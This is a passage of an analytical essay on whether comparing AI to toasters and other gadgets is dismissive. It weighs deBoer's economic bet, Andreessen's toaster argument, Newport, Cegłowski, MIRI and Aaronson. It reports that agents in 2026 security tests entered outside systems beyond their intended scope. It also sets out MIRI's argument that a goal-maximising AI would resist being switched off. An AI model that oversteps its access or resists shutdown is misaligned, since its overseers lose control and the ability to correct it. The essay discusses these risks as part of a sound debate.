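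AI is also creating jobs while companies build the equipment it needs. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026, compared with fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to data centres, where construction spending nearly doubled in a year. These jobs could hide losses elsewhere in the employment totals, and many of them will end when construction finishes.

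The evidence about young workers is mixed. In early 2026 Smith wrote that AI had not yet had a detectable negative effect on the job market, and that it probably wasn't destroying jobs for new graduates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found in October that French firms' permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no visible drop in total employment.

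A Statistics Canada study found that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy or cautious employers could explain much of the decline. Both findings can be true, because AI could be widening a gap that other factors opened. None of the 17 conditions in deBoer's wager is about age, so even a severe loss of first jobs might not violate any of them.

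### What the result in 2029 would show

A win for deBoer would be only weak evidence against superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that it will arrive by 2040. They give deBoer an 80 percent chance of winning even if it does, because most of the remaining years fall after the deadline, and a 95 percent chance if it doesn't. Their probability of superintelligence by 2040 should then fall from 50 to about 46 percent if he wins and rise to 80 percent if he loses.

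A loss for deBoer would have more effect because it would be more surprising, but its cause would matter a great deal. If software halved the number of translators and everything else stayed normal, he would lose because of fairly ordinary automation. He could also lose because of a pandemic or a financial crash, even if AI played no part. Productivity growth of 15 percent in a year would be much harder to explain without a system that can do most kinds of work.

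A win for deBoer would be stronger evidence against people who predicted an upheaval by 2029, especially if they were confident, but weak evidence against someone who expects a long delay between advances in the laboratory and their effects on the economy. Kling thought deBoer had a good chance of winning over the three years, but still expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six or eight.

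A longer bet avoids part of this problem. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet between Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Karnofsky, who has worked for years on the risks of AI. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so the bet is worth taking if he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in six. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history. Output would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to quadruple by 2044. China grew faster than that for decades while it caught up with richer countries, but the world as a whole has never come close to sustaining that rate.

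## Why critics call the comparison dismissive

Bets and statistics can settle how much AI changes the economy, but they rarely end the argument about gadgets, because many people object to the comparison itself as dismissive. Some say that anyone who compares a future AI to a toaster has already assumed what they need to prove, that the AI will stay a tool. Others complain that when they ask what would happen if a superintelligence existed, people change the subject to today's chatbots. Critics also say the comparison belittles people who worry about AI without addressing their reasons.

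These complaints are independent of each other. A perfectly polite comparison can assume its own conclusion, and a rude one can be accurate.

### The toaster argument

The best-known example is Marc Andreessen's toaster. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, wrote that AI doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, which is the mistake of giving something a property that things of its type cannot have, as if someone asked what Tuesday weighs. Written out, his argument has three premises:

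1. AI is a machine.
2. Machines are not alive.
3. Only living things have goals.
4. So AI has no goals, and cannot have the goal of killing us.

Nobody disputes that AI is a machine, and no machine today is alive in the biological sense. The argument therefore depends on the premise that only living things have goals. A toaster can't establish this premise, though it makes it look obvious. It has neither life nor goals, but it also lacks memory, language and any ability to plan, so we can't tell which missing property explains the missing goals. To find out, we need cases where something is alive but has no goals, or has goals but isn't alive.

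We also need a definition of goals that doesn't mention life. Let's say a system is goal-directed if, as circumstances change, it adjusts what it does in ways that tend to bring about a particular result.

| System | What it does when circumstances change | Goal-directed? | Alive? | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic toaster | Heats for the set time, even if the bread is burning | No | No | No |
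| Thermostat | Runs the heating for longer if somebody opens a window | Barely | No | No |
| Bacterium | Changes direction to swim towards sugar | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Presumably not |
| Chess program | Finds another plan when its opponent blocks the first | Yes, on the board | No | No |
| AI agent | Tries another route when a step fails | Yes, in many settings | No | Disputed |

A thermostat works by feedback. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of such systems, applied the idea to whole societies. As the psychologist Steven Pinker explains, Wiener thought laws, customs and institutions could carry feedback that lets a community pursue certain goals.

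A chess program is a clearer case than a thermostat. The best way to predict its next move is to ask what would help it win, and its programmers often can't say in advance what that move will be. Its goal is still limited to the game. An agent isn't confined in this way, because it can send messages, write programs and look for another way in when the first fails. During security tests in 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems while pursuing their assigned tasks, though nobody had meant them to. An agent doesn't need to be alive or have experiences to do this.

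Andreessen could reply that a thermostat "wants" a warm room only as a figure of speech, and that real wanting requires a living creature with feelings. That may be true, but then his conclusion is only that AI has no real wants, and we can't predict its behaviour from that. A chess program without real wants will still take its opponent's queen. The argument seems to work because "goal" means a felt desire in the premise and goal-directed behaviour in the conclusion.

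A machine can cause harm without deciding to, as toasters do when they start house fires. Wladawsky-Berger paraphrases Andreessen as saying that AI is no more likely to decide to kill you than your toaster is to decide to burn your house down, which addresses only deliberate harm.

Andreessen's one reason for linking goals to life is that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, and nothing comparable happened to AI. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will have animal instincts such as territoriality or revenge. But *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, explains how an AI could resist being switched off without a survival instinct. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. An AI that rated plans by how many paperclips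 they would produce would therefore give higher ratings to plans that kept it running, even though it had no fear of death.

That argument is about a system that single-mindedly maximises something, which real systems need not do. MIRI itself recommends research into AI that pursues limited tasks. Still, the example shows that evolution is only one possible source of behaviour that looks like self-preservation.

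### The best version of Andreessen's point

The same essay contains a better argument that doesn't need a premise about life. Andreessen writes that people build, own, use and control AI. Its goals, if we call them that, come from the people who train it and those who give it instructions. Companies have strong reasons to sell products that do what customers ask, and engineers can test a model, restrict its access or withdraw it. Nobody could do these things with a newly evolved predator. This argument also rightly holds people responsible when an AI system causes harm, because someone usually chose to build it, connect it or leave it running.

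The comparison is weakest in its use of the word "control", because people can build and own something without fully controlling it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, replied within a week that the idea that you will completely control any system you build is "obviously false". The Chernobyl reactor, for example, exploded even though its designers meant it to be safe. A toaster's maker can be confident of controlling it because its one function is fixed. The developers of a language model choose the data and the scoring, but they have to run tests to find out what the training produced.

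Critics can fairly complain that Andreessen assumes what he should prove, because he includes human control in his first description of AI, as if it were part of the definition. The same complaint would not be fair to everyone who expects AI to remain a tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, give reasons for expecting people to stay in control, and critics can examine those reasons. Their view of AI as a normal technology does not compare it to gadgets.

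In his margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out another problem. Andreessen promises every child an infinitely patient and infinitely compassionate AI tutor, then says a few pages later that AI is only mathematics and code and wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could reply that a child only needs a tutor that acts as if it were compassionate. But by the same reasoning, an AI that only acts as if it had a harmful goal can still hurt people.

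### Questions that begin with "what if"

People who ask what a superintelligence would do are often asking a conditional question, like an engineer who asks what would happen to a town if the dam broke. Saying that the dam looks sound does not answer the engineer's question, though it may be a reason to spend less time on it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that people who worry about superintelligence have forgotten that their arguments began by assuming it existed. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he imagines a speaker spending an hour telling a bioethics conference how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anybody expects to clone one. In Newport's account, a group of thinkers spent years asking what would happen *if* a rogue AI existed. After ChatGPT appeared, they began asking what would happen *when* one existed,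 without explaining how anyone would build it.

It helps to separate two probabilities:

chance of a disaster = chance that somebody builds a superintelligence × chance of a disaster if they do.

Someone who puts the chance that superintelligence is built at 10 percent, and the chance that it then causes a disaster at 20 percent, gets a 2 percent chance of disaster overall. A sceptic who cuts the first number to 1 percent gets 0.2 percent without disputing how a superintelligence would behave. Evidence that chatbots make silly mistakes mostly bears on the first number, so offering it to somebody who asked about the second is dismissive. The same evidence is relevant when people ask for money or laws, because the case for those depends on both numbers.

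A reader who signs as Steven and researches superintelligence safety replied at length under Newport's post. He agrees with Newport that language models are not the path to superintelligence, but thinks there is about an even chance that it will arrive by some other route within 20 years. He argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and disagreed mainly about whether it would take five years or fifteen, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. He asked Newport to say plainly whether he thinks superintelligence is impossible, more than 20 years away, or possible sooner but somehow not worth discussing.

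Steven also pointed out that people move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. But heaters have started many fires, so we know roughly how dangerous they are, and moving one takes almost no effort. His comparison justifies planning ahead, which takes few resources. It gives much less support to burdensome measures such as a ban on building larger models, where the size of both probabilities matters a great deal.

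Newport was right to ask for a mechanism, but his own evidence about the first probability has held up poorly. He wrote in 2025 that the best coding models struggled to produce programs more advanced than simple demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with the research tasks OpenAI's agents were completing a year later.

### Arguments about the idea and about the people

Cegłowski's October 2016 talk, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is probably the most influential attempt to explain why sensible people should not take superintelligence seriously. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended it. Cegłowski separates "inside" arguments, which address the idea on its merits, from "outside" arguments, which address the people who believe it and how the belief affects them. MIRI counts eleven of each.

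To explain the difference, he imagines visitors who come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. The inside view is that they answer every question and you are completely convinced. The outside view is that they wear strange robes and beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience indicates that this is a cult.

Maciej Cegłowski argues that a superintelligence on a server might be as helpless with us as Stephen Hawking would have been with a cat that refused to get into its carrier. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than the cat, but he could not have talked it in. MIRI replied that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier, and that people are much easier to persuade than cats because we act on words and abstract reasons. The reply is convincing about simple errands, but it doesn't show that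 a machine could talk people into acting against their own interests, a situation in which they are more like the cat.

Cegłowski's outside arguments are harsher. He says belief in superintelligence makes people grandiose, and that some of them begin to behave like the scheming machine they fear. He counts four ways in which a superintelligence is supposed to offer immortality, including the simulated resurrection of the dead, and concludes that the belief is a form of religion. Epstein has since made the same comparison in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, pointing to digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. Andreessen went further and called concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult.

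Whether such observations count as evidence depends on what else we know. If a smoke alarm often goes off when somebody makes toast, its record is a good reason not to run straight into the street when you hear it. Once you have looked in the kitchen, though, the record hardly matters, because you can see whether there is a fire. MIRI argues that the oddness of the people who hold a belief is likewise useful evidence at first, but loses most of its value once you have heard and assessed their reasons.

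Cegłowski answers this well by saying that some of us are poor judges of arguments. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. Someone who knows that any clever speaker can convince them has reason to keep relying on outside evidence even after hearing the case. But they should be equally wary of a funny and persuasive talk against superintelligence.

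Evidence about people is also legitimate when a claim rests on their word. If an executive says that an unreleased model can do remarkable things, we can judge the claim only by the executive's honesty and interests. As with hype, though, a trait counts against people only if it is more common among those who are wrong. Urgency and requests for money are weak evidence by this standard, since epidemiologists who correctly warn of a pandemic also speak urgently and ask for money. As MIRI says, religion and medical science both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can actually do it.

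Outside evidence can also favour the worriers. MIRI listed prominent researchers it considered respectable company for people who shared its concerns, and the list included Geoffrey Hinton years before his public warnings. Anyone who rejects the idea because Silicon Valley eccentrics believe it should also give some weight to Hinton.

Cegłowski's talk opens with an example of how to answer an absurd-sounding worry properly. In 1945, somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen atoms fuse in a chain reaction. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They did not dismiss the question by pointing out that earlier bombs had left the atmosphere alone, or by asking what sort of person would worry about such a thing. Cegłowski says they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions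 were fairly well understood. Nobody has equivalent laws for AI, so a confident dismissal is as hard to justify as a confident prediction.

He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it experimentally with 2016 technology. That is less true now, because researchers can put an AI agent in front of an obstacle and record whether it stops, asks for help or breaks a rule. However, these tests cannot show how a much more capable system would behave.

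### "It's just a program"

Many remarks that play down AI take the form "it's just X", a habit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "Justaism" in his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. People tell him that a language model is just a next-word predictor, a giant autocomplete or a statistical parrot, and conclude that fears of an AI takeover are fantasy. When a reader of his blog said that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilisation. He argues that what AI will do is a separate question from whether it will ever truly think.

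People who call a language model "just a program" or "just a text predictor" assume, without saying so, that nothing fitting that description could do what they are ruling out. The description itself is often correct, since a language model is a program and is trained to predict text. But *Hamlet* is also just a sequence of letters and spaces, and the brain is just cells exchanging chemicals and electrical signals. We can't infer from those descriptions what the play or the brain can do.

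In Aaronson's *I Had A Dream*, a colleague insists that AI is only a bigger lookup table, a list of stored questions with an answer beside each. But no table could list every possible question. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 1,000^20, or 10^60, strings of 20 words. If only one in a trillion trillion made sense as a question, that would still leave 10^36 questions, far more than all the world's computers could store. A model that gives sensible answers to most new questions must therefore be working out the answers somehow. This doesn't prove that it understands the questions, but it does mean that it isn't bound by the limits of a lookup table.

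A "just X" argument can be sound if the speaker names the limit that X imposes. The Bell Rocket Belt was just a rocket on a person's back, so it could never carry enough fuel for a long flight. deBoer makes both sound and unsound arguments of this kind about language models. He writes that the parrot description is true whatever the models can do, which makes it useless for predicting what they will do. But he also argues that a system that sometimes invents facts without warning is too risky for split-second medical decisions or large stock trades. Here he names a limit and the jobs it affects, so anyone can check whether the error rate is still too high.

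### What deflating comparisons are good for

A deflating comparison is often the quickest way to check a seller's claims. When a company advertises an AI toothbrush, it helps to ask what the product does that an ordinary toothbrush doesn't. deBoer cites the start-up Builder.ai, which he accuses of selling the work of people in India as AI. A customer would have been right to ask whether Builder.ai was just an outsourcing firm.

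Grand comparisons deserve at least as much suspicion as dismissive ones, because they also serve people's interests. Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, calls AI quite possibly the most important thing our civilisation has ever created, on a par with electricity and microchips and probably more important. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, points out that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and says that AI took its place when enthusiasm for crypto collapsed. His record is a fair reason to check his forecasts, but it doesn't affect whether the toaster argument is valid.

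Frightening comparisons can also benefit the industry. The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, argues that talk of a coming robot God distracts from the growing power of corporations. Cegłowski similarly worried about distraction from surveillance. MIRI expects the opposite, that attention to one danger of AI will draw attention to the others. Neither side offers measurements, and both effects could occur at once.

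deBoer's other defence is that believers meet ordinary doubt with anger. His main example is an essay in which Yascha Mounk criticised the writer Jia Tolentino, who had said, in deBoer's summary, that she doesn't like chatbots or find them useful and so doesn't use them. He finds it odd that people so sure of the future should take one writer's indifference personally. It is a reasonable complaint, since a prediction that AI will disappoint is an ordinary prediction and nobody needs to apologise for it.

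MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in. That belief explains part of the anger at jokes about toasters, but people who hold it still have to answer doubts. Some of their opponents have been bad-tempered too. According to Shin, Andreessen compared worry about AI to the hysteria of the Salem witch trials and the rise of Nazism.

deBoer does some belittling of his own. He says that believers are really begging for release from a life of pointless meetings, student loans and death. He also guessed that Mounk was defensive because he let chatbots do his writing, and added a correction after Mounk denied it and called the sentence libellous. The episode shows how unreliable guesses about motives are, even when the person making them is an experienced critic.

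Aaronson (2019), in *Book Review*, praised the journalist Tom Chivers for making sure he could correctly repeat the arguments of people who fear AI before he attacked them. By that standard Andreessen does badly. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, criticizes him for psychoanalysing the worriers and spending only a sentence on the issue itself. Jacobs made the same criticism. He agreed that AI has no plausible way to kill everyone, but thought Andreessen's argument for this was bad.

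Calling a comparison dismissive does not refute it, and the critic still has to find the false premise. Someone who laughs at a perpetual motion machine may be rude to the inventor but is right that it won't work, because energy is conserved.

### How to tell a fair comparison from a dismissive one

Asking what the speaker is claiming is more productive than arguing about tone. Readers can ask whether the comparison is meant to support a claim about AI's impact, nature or prospects, which feature shared by AI and gadgets the claim depends on, and what evidence would make the speaker withdraw it.

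| Comparison | Claim it supports | Feature that carries the inference | What should count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen: AI is like a toaster | AI will not turn on people | Neither is alive | Lifeless systems that pursue goals against their owners' wishes |
| deBoer: AI matters less than plumbing | AI's impact is small | Daily life has changed little | A break in any of his 17 economic conditions that AI plainly caused |
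| Cegłowski: fear of AI is like a religion | The fear is probably unfounded | It appeals to hopes of rescue and immortality | Experiments that support the fear, or good arguments from people without those hopes |
| Andreessen: AI is like electricity, or bigger | AI's impact will be enormous | Both are useful in almost every field | Wide use for decades with little effect on growth |

deBoer's comparison does well here, although he is often scornful, because his bet names the results that would prove him wrong. The toaster does worst. Andreessen demands that people who fear AI say what would falsify their hypothesis, which is a fair demand, but he never says what would falsify his own.
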